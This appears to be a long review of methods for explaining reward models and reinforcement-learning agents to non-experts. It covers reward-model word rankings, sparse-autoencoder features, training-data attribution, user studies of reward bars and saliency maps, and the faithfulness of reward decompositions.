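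To compare the models with people, the researchers used a website where 12,515 visitors had made about 1.8 million choices between pairs of things, people and concepts. They measured agreement between rankings on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Average agreement was 0.29 between a model and the website, and 0.55 between two models. Five of the models ranked "Unconditional love" first, but one ranked "Sports bra" first. ArmoRM ranked the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* first, so having 19 named ratings doesn't prevent odd rankings.

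The most serious finding is that "Black people" ranked about 203rd on the website but 6,591st on average in the models, out of roughly 7,500 items. Christian and colleagues suspect that training for harmlessness caused this. If a group's name appears mostly in offensive answers that people rejected, the reward model may learn to penalise the name. This can happen without any guideline asking for it, so reading the guidelines would not reveal it.

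The researchers also asked for the *worst* thing ever. Many tokens scored badly on both questions, so the second ranking was not simply the reverse of the first. The models' rankings also matched the website's less closely for its 100 lowest-ranked items than for its 100 highest. One possible reason is that people are always asked which answer is better and never which is worse, which may leave a reward model poor at distinguishing between bad answers.

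A journalist or an ethics committee could use a ranked list of words without learning any mathematics. Producing the list requires access to the reward model, though, and Christian and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no major lab had openly released such a model. People can also easily read stories into the list, as Atrey and colleagues found with saliency maps. Christian and colleagues interpret "freedom" and "opportunity" as a more individualistic picture of human value, but a model's preferences among single words may be a poor guide to how it scores a paragraph of medical advice. It is also unclear how much of a reward model's bias reaches the finished chatbot.

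### Features inside the reward model

A third group of methods looks inside the reward model for the activity that produces the score. The main tool is a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to represent this activity as a combination of features. There are many thousands of features, but only a few are active at once. Researchers hope that each feature will stand for one recognisable thing.

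Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built a reward model called SARM around this idea. They cut a language model off halfway through, put the autoencoder there, and computed the score directly from its features:

$$r(x,y) = \sum_i z_i w_i$$

Here $z_i$ is how active feature $i$ is and $w_i$ is its weight. SARM trains on ordinary comparisons, so unlike ArmoRM it does not need separate ratings for honesty or safety. Like reward bars, the features show the actual numbers that make up the total.

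The features don't come with names, so Zhang and colleagues collected passages that activated each one and had GPT-4o, a language model, describe what the passages had in common. One feature with a positive weight was labeled "Calculations and programming", and one with a negative weight was labeled "Harmful actions and advice". The labels are rough. A feature called "Ethical considerations" was also active on a routine invitation to ask further questions, so a user might think an answer had earned points for ethics when it had earned them for a polite ending.

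On RewardBench 2, a newer version of the test, the largest SARM scored 73.6, ahead of GPT-4.1 at 72.3 and ArmoRM at 66.5. Replacing the trained autoencoder with a random layer of the same size lowered the score to 68.4, so the features contribute to accuracy.

They also multiplied the weight of one safety feature. Scores for safe answers to safety questions rose, and scores for everything else hardly changed. Part of this follows from the formula, since changing $w_i$ can't affect an answer where $z_i$ is zero. The test also showed that this feature was active mainly where it should have been.

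Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, used a similar autoencoder to find the features that matter for safety. For every feature, they added up its activity in the answers people chose ($h^+$) and in the answers people rejected ($h^-$), then calculated

$$s = \frac{h^+ - h^-}{h^+ + h^- + C}$$

where $C$ is a constant that stops rarely active features from getting extreme values. A positive $s$ means that the feature is more active in chosen answers. GPT-4o then rated how relevant the leading features were to safety, from 1 to 5, and the researchers kept 32 with the top rating. In a check on 500 random features, GPT-4o and human raters gave the same rating more than 80% of the time and never differed by more than 2.

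The top feature shows how misleading a label can be. GPT-4o described it as content that engages in or promotes harmful, explicit or discriminatory material. But its $s$ was +0.59, so it was much more active in the answers people preferred. Perhaps it responds to any discussion of harm, including a refusal that explains why a request is harmful. A layperson who saw only the label would think the reward model rewarded abuse.

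Developers can use the features to filter training data. Shi and colleagues used them to score each training comparison and removed the 4% that did least to support safety. A reward model retrained on the rest scored 94.20 on the safety part of RewardBench, up from 92.30, and a larger one went from 94.86 to 96.46. When they removed a random 4% instead, the scores were 92.97 and 94.32. Removing more than 4% brought no further improvement.

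The software library *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) instead traces the score to parts of the reward model itself. The score is a sum of contributions from the model's layers, and the library can list these contributions in about ten seconds. It can also test how much a part matters by replacing its activity during a good answer with its activity during a bad one and measuring how the score changes. Doing this for all 64 parts takes about half an hour per pair of answers.

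The two measurements disagreed when Nadaf compared them in ArmoRM and another public reward model, Skywork. On a scale where 1 means that they ranked the parts identically and 0 means that the rankings were unrelated, the average was −0.03 for ArmoRM and −0.26 for Skywork. In one Skywork example, the part with the largest contribution was in the last layer, and swapping it had almost no effect. The part that had the largest effect when swapped was in the first layer. Nadaf's explanation is that later parts can replace each other, but nothing can replace the early ones.

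The comparison used only one pair of answers for each of three qualities in each model, so the exact figures could easily change. It is still a useful warning to reviewers who receive a chart of which parts of a reward model "produced" a score. Even if the parts add up correctly to the score, reviewers can't tell from the chart what would happen if one of them behaved differently.

All three tools are for specialists. A developer could build something simpler on top of them, such as a short list of labelled features beside an answer, but non-experts would have to rely on the labels, which the examples above give them reason to doubt. Outsiders can't use the tools on a reward model that a company keeps private.

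### Which comparisons taught it that?

Liu and colleagues explain a bad answer by finding the training comparisons that led to its high score. For a rambling reply, these might be three cases where people preferred the longer of two answers.

Their method relies on the last step of a typical reward model, which turns a list of internal numbers $\phi$ into a score by multiplying each by a weight and adding up the results. For each training comparison, we can subtract the rejected answer's $\phi$ from the chosen answer's. Training adjusts the weights to raise the scores of these differences, so an answer tends to score highly if its own $\phi$ resembles some of them.

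The nearest comparisons are easy to find, but even the nearest may be far away. Liu and colleagues therefore look for a small group of nearby comparisons whose weighted average matches the answer exactly. Take a reward model with just two internal numbers and weights of 0.6 and 0.2:

| | Internal numbers | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in comparison 1 | (3, 0) | 1.8 |
| Difference in comparison 2 | (1, 2) | 1.0 |
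| Answer to explain | (2, 1) | 1.4 |

The answer is halfway between the two differences, and so is its score. Each comparison accounts for half of the explanation.

If no average matches, the method explains the closest point that an average can match. Trying every possible group of comparisons would take far too long, so the program starts with the nearest comparison and adds others until their average matches.

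A match of this kind shows only a resemblance. To show that the comparisons caused the score, we would have to remove them and see whether the score fell. The second half of the method does something close to this by making the reward model unlearn the comparisons and then adjusting the chatbot. Liu and colleagues report that this improves on ordinary RLHF.

Of all the explanations of a reward model, this one may suit laypeople best, because it shows them a few questions with the answers that people chose and rejected. A patient could judge from these whether those people had good judgement. However, a specialist has to find the examples, and needs the full set of training comparisons to do so. Laypeople could also easily blame the labellers unfairly, since a choice that was sensible for one question can have bad effects on another.

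### Robots that ask for help

Robots can also learn a reward from people, and that reward is often simple enough to describe in a sentence. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) uses a robot arm that carries a cup of coffee across a table. The arm's reward is a weighted sum of four features: how upright the cup is, how high it is above the table, and how far the arm stays from a laptop and from a person. People guide the arm through the task by hand, and the robot infers the weights from their movements.

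Someone might keep the cup upright every time but move it past the laptop at distances of 10, 40 and 25 centimetres. Perhaps they don't care about the laptop, or perhaps they were too busy watching the coffee. The robot can't tell which from the movements alone.

The method treats this variation as a warning sign. It compares how much each feature varies in the person's demonstrations with how much it varies in simulated ones, where the demonstrator either did or didn't take that feature into account. It also uses a language model to rule out features irrelevant to the task. The robot then tells the person, for example, "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and asks for more demonstrations. When it learns from these, it gives most weight to the feature it asked about and relies on the original demonstrations for the other features.

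Twelve people tried this with a real robot arm. Each gave demonstrations under three conditions: with no guidance, after watching the robot do the task as it had learned it so far, and after hearing which feature it was uncertain about. The demonstrations given after this explanation improved the learned reward by an average of 0.021, on a scale where 1 is the full range from the worst possible movement to the best. Those from the other two conditions made the reward slightly worse, by 0.018 with no guidance and 0.016 after watching the robot.

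The difference was statistically significant, but it depended on the special weighting. When the researchers applied the same weighting in all three conditions, the explanation no longer had a significant advantage, and without any weighting its gain became a loss of 0.017. The explanation did change what people paid attention to. Most said they had concentrated on the feature the robot named, whereas people who had only watched the robot often misjudged what it was missing. The explanation did not significantly reduce their workload. Five people preferred it, five preferred watching the robot, and two preferred no guidance.

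Asking for another demonstration also makes the person repeat a task they struggled with the first time. A follow-up paper, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), had the robot show two possible movements and ask which was better, much as people compare a chatbot's answers. The robot focuses its questions on the features that the demonstrations left unclear, and can tell the person which feature to look at.

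Another 12 people tested four versions of this on simulated movements: with the targeted questions, with the explanation, with both and with neither. They answered ten questions for each of two tasks. Each addition significantly improved the learned reward, and using both improved it more than either alone. With the explanation, people found the questions easier, understood their purpose better and reported less workload. They did not feel significantly better able to express what the robot needed to learn, and their rankings showed no significant preference among the four versions.

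Some participants disliked having to concentrate on one feature. One wasn't sure how much to prioritize it over the others, and another preferred to weigh the features personally. Their concern was justified in simulations where the demonstrations had left one feature unclear. There, the learned reward improved quickly with explained questions and then got worse, because answers about the laptop alone don't show how much it matters compared with the coffee.

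Unlike most explanations of reward models, these sentences are clearly ones laypeople can act on, because the robot's reward has four features with familiar names. A chatbot's reward model doesn't have features like these. In both studies, the researchers also made sure that the robot always named the right feature. In simulation, the diagnosis was sometimes wrong, and the robot then discarded what it had correctly learned about a feature and had to ask about it again.

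## Do non-experts understand the network better with these explanations?

Reward bars seem to help non-experts describe what a network prioritises. The evidence that they help anyone predict its next move is much weaker. Forecasts of future reward did little to help people work out a network's goal.

Researchers can test understanding by having people describe how a network works, predict what it will do, or say what it was trained to achieve. They can also ask people to rate their own understanding. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, argue that these self-ratings measure users' opinions, not whether an explanation works. Two of the experiments below used both tests and self-ratings, and the results often differed.

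### A tank with six kinds of reward

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* tested 124 people at Oregon State University. None of them were majoring in computer science or had taken a course in AI. *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020) reports on the same experiment at greater length.

Participants watched a network control a tank in a simple war game. Each quarter of the map around the tank contains an object, and the network must attack one of the four each turn. It gains points when enemies lose health and loses points when friends or its own tank do. After destroying something, the tank moves to a new map with its remaining health, so an attack that earns many points now may shorten the game.

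The designers split the reward into six parts, such as damage to enemy forts and destruction of friendly ones. With four possible targets, a full set has 24 reward bars. The saliency maps showed how strongly a prediction depended on properties of each object, including its health, its size and whether it was a friend or an enemy.

The study had four groups of about 31 participants. One group saw reward bars, one saw saliency maps, one saw both and one saw neither. At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted which object the tank would attack and gave their reasons. They saw what the tank did, along with any explanation their group received, only after answering.

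At the end, every participant described how the network made its decisions. The researchers gave each description up to 25 points for each of four ideas: the network acts consistently, it maximises its score, it attacks enemies rather than friends, and it prefers large, healthy targets. They added a few points for extra insights and subtracted a few for errors.

People who saw both explanations scored significantly higher than people who saw neither (p = .005), but people who saw only the bars or only the saliency maps did not. As a group, the people who saw bars, with or without maps, scored significantly higher than everyone else (p = .0123). The same comparison for maps was not significant (p = .0858).

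The pooled result is weaker evidence for reward bars than it appears, because about half of the people in the pool had also seen saliency maps, and their scores could account for much of the difference. The group that saw both also had up to four rows of maps, while the maps-only group had one, so some of the benefit may have come from the additional maps.

The marking scheme probably also raised the marks of people who saw the bars. A quarter of the basic marks went to people who said that the network maximises its score, and 36 of the 46 people who said so had seen bars. The tutorial had introduced the bars as the AI's prediction of its future score, so some of these people may have been repeating the tutorial.

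Half of the participants were engineering students and 78% had played at least ten hours of strategy games, so they were hardly typical of patients or nurses. People with these backgrounds wrote better descriptions in the two groups without bars, but background made little difference in the two groups with bars. This result is more encouraging for people without a technical background. The bars may have supplied some of what engineers and gamers could work out for themselves, although the groups are too small to be sure.

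### The mistake that only bar viewers noticed

The network's predictions had a fault the researchers call "paranoia". The bars for harming friends were often strongly negative even when the tank was about to attack an enemy. Yet the trained network appeared never to attack a friend unless it had no other target.

The fault came from the learning rule. The designers used a form of drSARSA, so the predictions still accounted for random attacks on friends, although these had stopped when training ended.

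All eight participants who described this fault had seen reward bars. One wrote that the AI seemed afraid of being sent to a map with four friendly forts, where it would have to damage its own side. People who saw only the game had little chance of discovering the fault because it was in the predictions.

This is the best evidence in the study that reward bars can show something that behaviour doesn't. It is also evidence that the bars are easy to misread or ignore, since more than 50 other people saw them and didn't mention the problem. A hospital could not rely on one nurse or committee member to spot such a fault.

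Saliency maps drew people's attention to a change in the tank's behavior when it was close to destruction. It stopped protecting itself and made what the researchers call suicide attacks. Of the 15 people who mentioned this change, 10 had seen the maps.

### Predicting the next attack

The 14 predictions gave no clear winner, and none of the groups improved as the session went on. As in the study by Iyer and colleagues, the results varied widely from one situation to another:

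| Decisions | Situation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 5, 13 | Easy choices | At least 75% correct without any explanation |
| 3, 4, 7 | An enemy tank is on the map | The two groups with bars did best |
| 6, 9, 11 | Various | People with both explanations did worst, and people with neither did best |
| 10, 12 | The best target is neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies | No group did better than guessing (25%) |

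The bars helped some people predict how the network would treat enemy tanks. The network ignored a tank unless it was the only enemy, even when the tank was threatening a friendly city. Most people expected the network to defend the city, and 77% got decision 4 wrong. People who had seen bars were more likely to realise that destroying a fort would earn more. None of the six parts of the reward is named after enemy tanks, which may have made it easier to see that the network ignored them.

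Everyone in the bars-only group got Decision 10 wrong. The researchers think the tank's own health was important here, and the maps, unlike the bars, showed how much the network's predictions depended on health. A few people with both explanations combined them and got the right answer.

Decisions 6, 9 and 11 are the strongest evidence that more explanation isn't always better. On decision 6, one person with no explanation correctly predicted that the tank would attack the enemy with the least health. A person with both explanations tried to consider the tank's health, which side each object was on and the enemies' health, and chose the wrong target.

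If all four groups predicted equally well, the group with both explanations would come last and the group with neither would come first in about one of every 12 decisions. Over 14 decisions, we would expect this pattern about once by luck alone, so seeing it three times is only weak evidence that the groups differed.

Other measurements suggest that people had too much to look at. Seeing both explanations added more time to each decision than the sum of the time added by bars alone and by maps alone. The group that saw both ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined. People who saw bars reported significantly higher mental demand than people who saw only maps (p = .007).

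The reward bars also changed how people predicted the network's actions. Many tried to imagine which target would have the tallest bars, and the bars-only group mentioned the current state of the game less often than any other group. Imagining the bars is a sensible strategy for people who can guess them correctly, but it draws attention away from the map. Anderson and colleagues conclude that it is still unclear whether the bars helped people make predictions.

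Participants always made their prediction before seeing the bars for that decision, so the experiment tested whether earlier explanations had taught them how the network works. It did not test whether the bars would help a dispatcher who can see them while deciding whether to override a robot.

### How much of the reward function to show

Explaining less is one way to reduce the mental effort. Another line of research tests this on explanations of the reward function rather than of a network's predictions. *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) gives a practical reason to explain rewards. When a robot learns its reward from a person, as the coffee-carrying arm did, the person can teach it faster if they can see what it has learned incorrectly.

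A common type of reward function is a weighted sum, $R(s) = \omega^T \Phi(s)$, where $\Phi(s)$ lists features of the current situation and $\omega$ lists their weights. The hospital robot's features might include its distance from people, its speed and the noise it makes. A direct explanation shows people the features and weights. An abstraction instead groups related features under a broader heading, such as "keeps patients comfortable".

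*An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022) compared a wide range of explanations for reward functions with different numbers of features. With more features, people understood the reward less well and reported a higher workload. Direct information about the reward was effective regardless of the number of features, but workload was higher when people saw all or nearly all of it. Abstractions helped people understand the reward better than any other approach except direct information. When the reward function was complex, people who saw abstractions also reported a lower workload and rated the explanation more favourably.

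The plainest explanation, a full list of features and weights, worked but took effort to understand. It is probably the right one for a certifier who has an afternoon to study it. An abstraction would suit a nurse who has to look after patients at the same time.

Somebody still has to decide which features belong together. Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, have a computer do it by solving

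$$\max \; I(Y;Z) - \beta\, I(X;Z)$$

Here $X$ stands for the features, $Y$ for the reward and $Z$ for the groups that people see. $I(Y;Z)$ is how much information the groups keep about the reward. $I(X;Z)$ is the explanation's complexity, meaning how much detail the groups keep about the features. A larger $\beta$ penalizes complexity more, which produces fewer, broader groups.

Suppose a robot's reward depends on which of eight equally common areas of the hospital it is in, and the rewards are −10, −8, −6, −4, 4, 6, 8 and 10. The explanation can list all eight or put areas with similar rewards together and give only each group's average:

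| Groups | Complexity | Average error in the reward |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 bits | 0 |
| 4 | 2 bits | 1 |
| 2 | 1 bit | 2 |

With two groups, a nurse learns only that the robot should avoid four areas and seek out the other four. She would estimate the reward in each area to avoid as −7, although the true values range from −10 to −4.

Sanneman and colleagues tested explanations like these on people in two tasks, one about finding a way across a grid and one about collecting coloured samples. In both tasks, more complex explanations were associated with a higher workload, and explanations with larger errors with a poorer understanding of what earned reward. People's understanding of how the agent would behave was related to the size of the error in the grid task but not in the colour task, where the pictures were more complicated.

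In *Transparent Value Alignment*, a doctoral thesis on explaining robots' goals to people, Sanneman (2023) analysed four measures of how closely a person's idea of a robot's reward function matches the real one. The measures fell into two groups, one about the features and their weights and the other about the resulting behaviour. This distinction matters for all reward-based explanations, because a person could know every weight and still be unable to predict what the robot will do.

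Knowing the reward function perfectly would help her only if the robot had learned to pursue that reward. The network in CoinRun, for example, had not learned to pursue its reward. To find out what a trained network prioritises, people need explanations based on the network itself.

### Ranking a network's priorities

*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022) gives the clearest evidence in favour of reward bars. The researchers recruited 164 people online for a driving task and another 164 for a Pac-Man task. After they removed people who failed an attention check or answered suspiciously fast, 127 remained for the driving task and 159 for Pac-Man.

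The driving task used four networks, which controlled a car on a motorway. Each received different rewards for the same behaviour:

| Network | Changing lanes | Speeding up | Keeping to the right-hand lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Good Citizen | 3 | 1 | 8 |
| Fast and Furious | 5 | 8 | 1 |
| Dazed and Confused | 8 | 1 | 5 |
| Basic | 0 | 0 | 15 |

Participants looked at eight moments from each network's driving, without seeing these numbers, and compared the parts of the reward in pairs. For example, they had to say whether a network prioritized speed, the right-hand lane or both equally. Guessing would be right about a third of the time. The Pac-Man task worked the same way, with three networks, five moments each and rewards for ordinary pellets, power pills and blue ghosts.

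The experiment had four groups. Two saw moments that HIGHLIGHTS selected because the choice of action mattered a lot, and two saw randomly selected moments. Within each pair, one group watched short videos and the other saw still images with reward bars. The results of the groups with reward bars are more impressive because those groups saw no videos.

Both groups with bars ranked the priorities significantly better than both groups without them, in the driving task (p between .014 and .018) and in the Pac-Man task (p < .001 for every comparison).

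HIGHLIGHTS helped less. It made a significant difference only in Pac-Man, among people without bars, whose rankings improved (p = .002). Septon and colleagues suggest that the bars suited the question so well that it hardly mattered which moments people saw.

The selected moments may have been more useful when two priorities were close together. Fast and Furious earned 8 points for speed and 5 for changing lanes, and one Pac-Man network had similar Q-values for blue ghosts and ordinary pellets. The share of correct answers for these two networks was:

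| What people saw | Fast and Furious | Blue-ghost network |
|---|---|---|
| Random videos | 18% | 12% |
| HIGHLIGHTS videos | 26% | 30% |
| Random moments with bars | 44% | 20% |
| HIGHLIGHTS moments with bars | 55% | 31% |

The uncertainty ranges around these figures are wide and overlap, so the figures are only weak evidence that combining the two methods helps. Bars also don't make every question easy, since no group did better than guessing on the blue-ghost network.

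The way the researchers decided the correct answers makes the Pac-Man result look stronger than it is. A Pac-Man maze contains far more ordinary pellets than ghosts, so a network may concentrate on pellets even if each one earns very little. Because the reward function therefore couldn't reveal a network's priorities, the researchers judged them from its Q-values and actions over several full games. The bars display Q-values, so people who saw them saw some of the evidence used to set the correct answers. The driving result is more convincing in this respect because the order of the rewards was fixed before training.

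### Working out the goal

People did much worse in a newer experiment. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, trained four networks to play Ms. Pac-Man, each with its own goal:

- **Eat dots:** +1 for each dot.
- **Eat energy pills and ghosts:** +1 for each energy pill and +1 for each blue ghost.
- **Survive:** +0.5 for every step alive.
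- **Lose a life:** −0.5 for every step alive, so the best policy is to get caught quickly.

The 100 participants saw a screen from the game with an explanation of one network's behaviour and chose which of four goals the network was pursuing. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. Each participant answered four questions for each of four kinds of explanation, which gave 400 answers per kind.

People did best with a video of what the network had done in a similar situation during training, identifying the goal correctly 53.0% of the time. They were right 34.9% of the time with a forecast of the network's rewards over the next 40 steps, shown as a chart and summarized in words. They were right 28.7% of the time with a sentence describing the network's next action, and 22.5% with a SARFA saliency map.

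The forecasts therefore beat guessing by about 10 percentage points, but most of that came from one goal. People recognised "lose a life" from its forecast 50.5% of the time. For the overall average to be 34.9%, the average for the other three goals must have been

$$\frac{4 \times 34.9 - 50.5}{3} \approx 29.7\%$$

which is close to guessing. About two thirds of the forecasts' advantage came from "lose a life".

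Towers and colleagues suggest that people could recognise "lose a life" from the minus signs, because it is the only goal with negative rewards. To tell the other goals apart, they had to connect the size and timing of the rewards with a rule. Someone who knew the rules well could do this in principle, because survival earns a small reward at every step and dots earn rewards at intervals, but most participants evidently could not. Even for "lose a life", about half of the answers were wrong.

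The results for saliency maps are worse than the average suggests, because the most common answer was wrong for all four goals. For example, when the network's goal was to lose a life, people most often thought its goal was to eat dots. They seem to have assumed that the highlighted objects mattered to the network for the same reasons they would matter to a human player.

The sentences about the next action misled people in another way. People chose "survive" 144 times out of 400, although it was correct only 100 times, and chose "lose a life" 86 times. Towers and colleagues suspect people prefer to believe a network is doing something sensible. That preference would be worrying in a reviewer, whose job includes finding networks that have learned something foolish.

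The videos also worked better for some goals than others. People recognised "eat energy pills and ghosts" 69.3% of the time but "eat dots" only 40.5%, and they mistook "eat dots" for "eat energy pills and ghosts" slightly more often than they identified it correctly. The two strategies can look alike for a few seconds. Still, the best explanation in this experiment showed people behaviour without mentioning reward.

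The researchers list several limitations. Some participants found the survey or the explanations confusing, there were only four questions per explanation, and there were no attention checks after the introductory questions. The networks also played imperfectly, so a clumsy attempt to survive might look like an attempt to lose.

### Why the two experiments seem to disagree

Septon and colleagues found that reward explanations helped people considerably, but Towers and colleagues found that they helped very little. Their results differ mostly because they gave people different tasks.

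In the driving task, the chart's bars were labelled with the possible priorities, and the questions used the same names, so people could answer by comparing the bars across several moments. One Pac-Man participant justified an answer by saying that the graph "clearly shows" a preference for normal pills. In the goal experiment, the forecast showed the amount and timing of rewards but not their source. From a single moment in the game, people had to imagine the series of rewards each goal would produce and choose the goal that best matched the forecast.

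Towers and colleagues did not test reward bars, which would have made their task almost trivial. A network that earns points only for dots would have a single bar, and the developers' label for it, "dots", would reveal the answer.

The success of reward bars depends on how well the designers named the parts of the reward beforehand. A nurse can learn from the bars that a robot prioritizes avoiding bumps over speed, because the designers made these separate parts of the reward. She is unlikely to learn about a priority they didn't name.

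Labelled bars aren't always enough. In the similar motorway task by Amitai and colleagues, people did better when they had videos as well as bars. The goal experiment also suggests that examples of behaviour are worth adding, since its videos did much better than its forecasts.

Towers and colleagues overstate how much the two studies agree. Septon and colleagues had participants rank parts of the reward, and those shown bars did significantly better. Towers and colleagues say the participants picked the better of two networks, and count the study among those that found poor performance despite high confidence. In both studies, though, people's own ratings were a poor guide to how well they performed.

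### Confidence and satisfaction

In the driving task, the bars improved people's rankings but not their confidence or their satisfaction with the explanation. In Pac-Man, the groups with bars, HIGHLIGHTS or both gave average satisfaction ratings between 5.34 and 5.39 out of 7, compared with 4.93 for random videos. People with bars performed much better than people with HIGHLIGHTS videos, but the two groups were about equally satisfied, so comparing the methods by satisfaction alone would have missed the difference in performance.

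The goal experiment asked for a confidence rating with every answer. Combining the two lowest and the two highest ratings gives the following results:

| Explanation | Correct when unconfident | Correct when neutral | Correct when confident | Average rating for understanding (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video from training | 38% | 49% | 57% | 3.56 |
| Reward forecast | 35% | 33% | 37% | 3.01 |
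| Next action in words | 33% | 29% | 28% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 18% | 25% | 24% | 3.23 |

People's confidence was a useful sign of their accuracy only with the videos. With the forecasts, people were about as accurate when they felt unsure as when they felt sure. They were confident in 180 of their 400 answers, and 114 of those 180 were wrong. Across all four kinds of explanation, people were confident in more than half of their answers but got only 38% of those right.

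Some overconfidence is normal in a hard quiz, but it is more serious here because people use explanations to make decisions, such as whether to let a robot carry on. Someone who wrongly feels sure that they understand the robot has no reason to ask for help.

The ratings for understanding would also mislead anyone choosing between explanations. People rated the next-action sentences almost as highly as the videos, although they were correct about half as often with the sentences. The forecasts came last in the ratings but second in accuracy. Anyone can understand that a character is about to move left, but the next-action sentences explained very little about why.

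## Do reward explanations tell the truth about the network?

Even someone who reads reward bars correctly will be misled if the bars are wrong. In the preprint of their study, Septon and colleagues give the usual reason for trusting the bars, which is that their values are "learned through the agent's training and reflect its true decision-making policy". A saliency map, by contrast, comes from analysing a network after training, so it may not match how the network decides.

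Reward explanations are partly accurate, since a decomposed DQN does choose its actions by adding up the numbers in the chart. But people also take a bar labelled "bump" as a forecast of bumps and the tallest bar as a sign of the network's goal, and training doesn't guarantee that either reading is correct. *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* points out that the bars also don't show which parts of the situation produced each Q-value.

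### A true cause can be a false forecast

Under HRA, the robot with medicine for two wards waits forever because the network gives waiting a value of 9 for ward A and 7.2 for ward B. Both values are false as forecasts, since a robot that never moves delivers nothing. So the bars can accurately show what the network calculated and still be wrong about the rewards the robot will receive.

The bars that Septon and colleagues showed people may have this fault. They trained their networks with Double DQN, a version of Q-learning that uses two copies of the network. One copy, with weights $\theta$, picks the next action, and the other, with weights $\theta^-$, supplies its value:

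$$\text{target} = r + \gamma\, Q\big(s',\, \arg\max_a Q(s',a;\theta);\, \theta^-\big)$$

According to the preprint, Septon and colleagues implemented HRA, with an update that uses each head individually. If so, each head is updated using the next action that scores highest on that head alone. The bar for speed then describes a car that will be driven only for speed from the next step onwards, and the bar for the right-hand lane describes a different car, driven only to be in that lane. The published version fits this reading, since it says that each Q-function covers only its own component's reward, both now and in the future. The wording doesn't completely settle the matter, but the line that selects the next action in the paper's linked Pac-Man code would.

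HRA bars could still have helped participants rank the car's priorities, because a component with larger rewards tends to have larger values under any of the learning rules. However, participants had read in the instructions that the network tries to maximise its total score from all its future actions. The bars would match this description poorly, because each assumes a different future and they therefore don't add up to a forecast of that score.

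As a sanity check, Septon and colleagues compared networks with and without decomposition on the motorway task and found that they collected similar amounts of reward. That shows the decomposition didn't harm the driving, but it isn't evidence that the components are right. Juozapaitis and colleagues note that HRA's components can misdescribe its policy even when the policy performs well.

This fault is avoidable. drQ and the network in *Causal State Distillation* use the same action for every head, the one with the highest total. But a sound learning rule can still produce bad forecasts, as MacGlashan and colleagues found when they compared each component's predictions with the rewards that followed in Lunar Lander.

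Most predictions matched the true values well. The prediction for landing was wrong near the end of each flight, where it stayed flat while the true value kept rising. The simulator waits many steps after touchdown before it gives the landing reward. Nothing in the network's input changes during the wait, so its prediction couldn't reflect whether the reward was 50 steps away or one. When the researchers added an input that counted the time since the lander stopped moving, the predictions improved markedly.

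They also found that the prediction for crashing, which can only bring a penalty, drifted above zero after the network had learned to land. Forcing the prediction to stay negative fixed this, but the lander flew no better or worse than before. Good behaviour is therefore weak evidence that the forecasts shown in the bars are accurate. MacGlashan and colleagues warn that these values are the network's estimates and may lead people to incorrect conclusions.

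### The part that predicts and the part that acts

In an actor-critic network, an engineer could delete the critic after training without changing the agent's behaviour. An explanation based on the critic is therefore true only if the actor has learned to pursue the reward the critic predicts.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* tests this directly on a CoinRun network trained with the coin always beside the wall at the end of the level. The researchers averaged the critic's output over 950 images from different stages of the game, with and without a visible coin. The output was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. Anyone explaining the network through its critic would conclude that the character was heading for the wall.

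The researchers then made the wall permeable. If the character had been heading for the wall, it should have stopped there or come back after passing through. It kept going right all 114 times it reached the wall, although the critic's value had peaked just before it. The critic had learned to predict reward at the wall, but the actor had learned to move right. During training the wall was solid, so moving right looked the same as heading for the wall.

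So the critic-based explanation would have fitted everything the character did in training but failed once the difference mattered. It would also have described the critic accurately, so the mistake would be hard to find by studying the critic more closely.

The connection is closer in soft actor-critic than in the CoinRun network, whose actor learned from the rewards it received. MacGlashan and colleagues designed their influence measure for critics that predict Q-values, and an ideal version of it would compare two complete policies:

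$$I^*_i(s) = \lVert \pi^*(s) - \pi^*_{\neg i}(s) \rVert$$

Here $\pi^*$ is the best policy for the full reward and $\pi^*_{\neg i}$ is the best policy without component $i$. Finding the second policy requires solving the task again for each component. The practical measure uses one small improvement step instead, so it shows how the critic would change the actor now. Earlier updates may not have changed the actor in the way the critic indicated, and the CoinRun result is a reason to check. If a robot has only a few possible actions, using a DQN avoids the problem.

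### The designer decides what counts as a reason

The components of a reward come from its designers, and different components can give different explanations of the same behaviour. Take the self-driving car that brakes instead of overtaking. Its minimal sufficient explanation named safety and lane rules. Now suppose the designers had counted lane rules as part of safety, or had combined safety and progress into one component called "good driving":

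| Components | Braking minus overtaking | Total | Reasons in MSX⁺ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Safety +6, lane rules +3, comfort +1, progress −6.5, fuel −0.5 | +3 | Safety, lane rules |
| Lane rules counted under safety | Safety +9, comfort +1, progress −6.5, fuel −0.5 | +3 | Safety |
| Safety and progress combined | Good driving −0.5, lane rules +3, comfort +1, fuel −0.5 | +3 | Lane rules |

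The car brakes in all three cases because its choice depends only on the total. In the second row, the disadvantages still total 7, but safety is now 9 and outweighs them alone, so a passenger would hear that the car braked for safety. In the third row, safety and progress are combined into one small number that hides the conflict between them, so the passenger would hear that the car braked to obey the lane rules.

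Every number in these explanations is correct, so testing the forecasts would not reveal the problem. A company could choose the second grouping to look careful, but programmers are more likely to arrive at it by accident, since they group rewards in whatever way suits the code.

A reviewer who has the original five components can undo some of this. Because Q-values add, the reviewer can work out the other two rows in seconds and see whether the named reasons change. But if the network has a single head for safety and lane rules together, nobody can separate them without training new heads.

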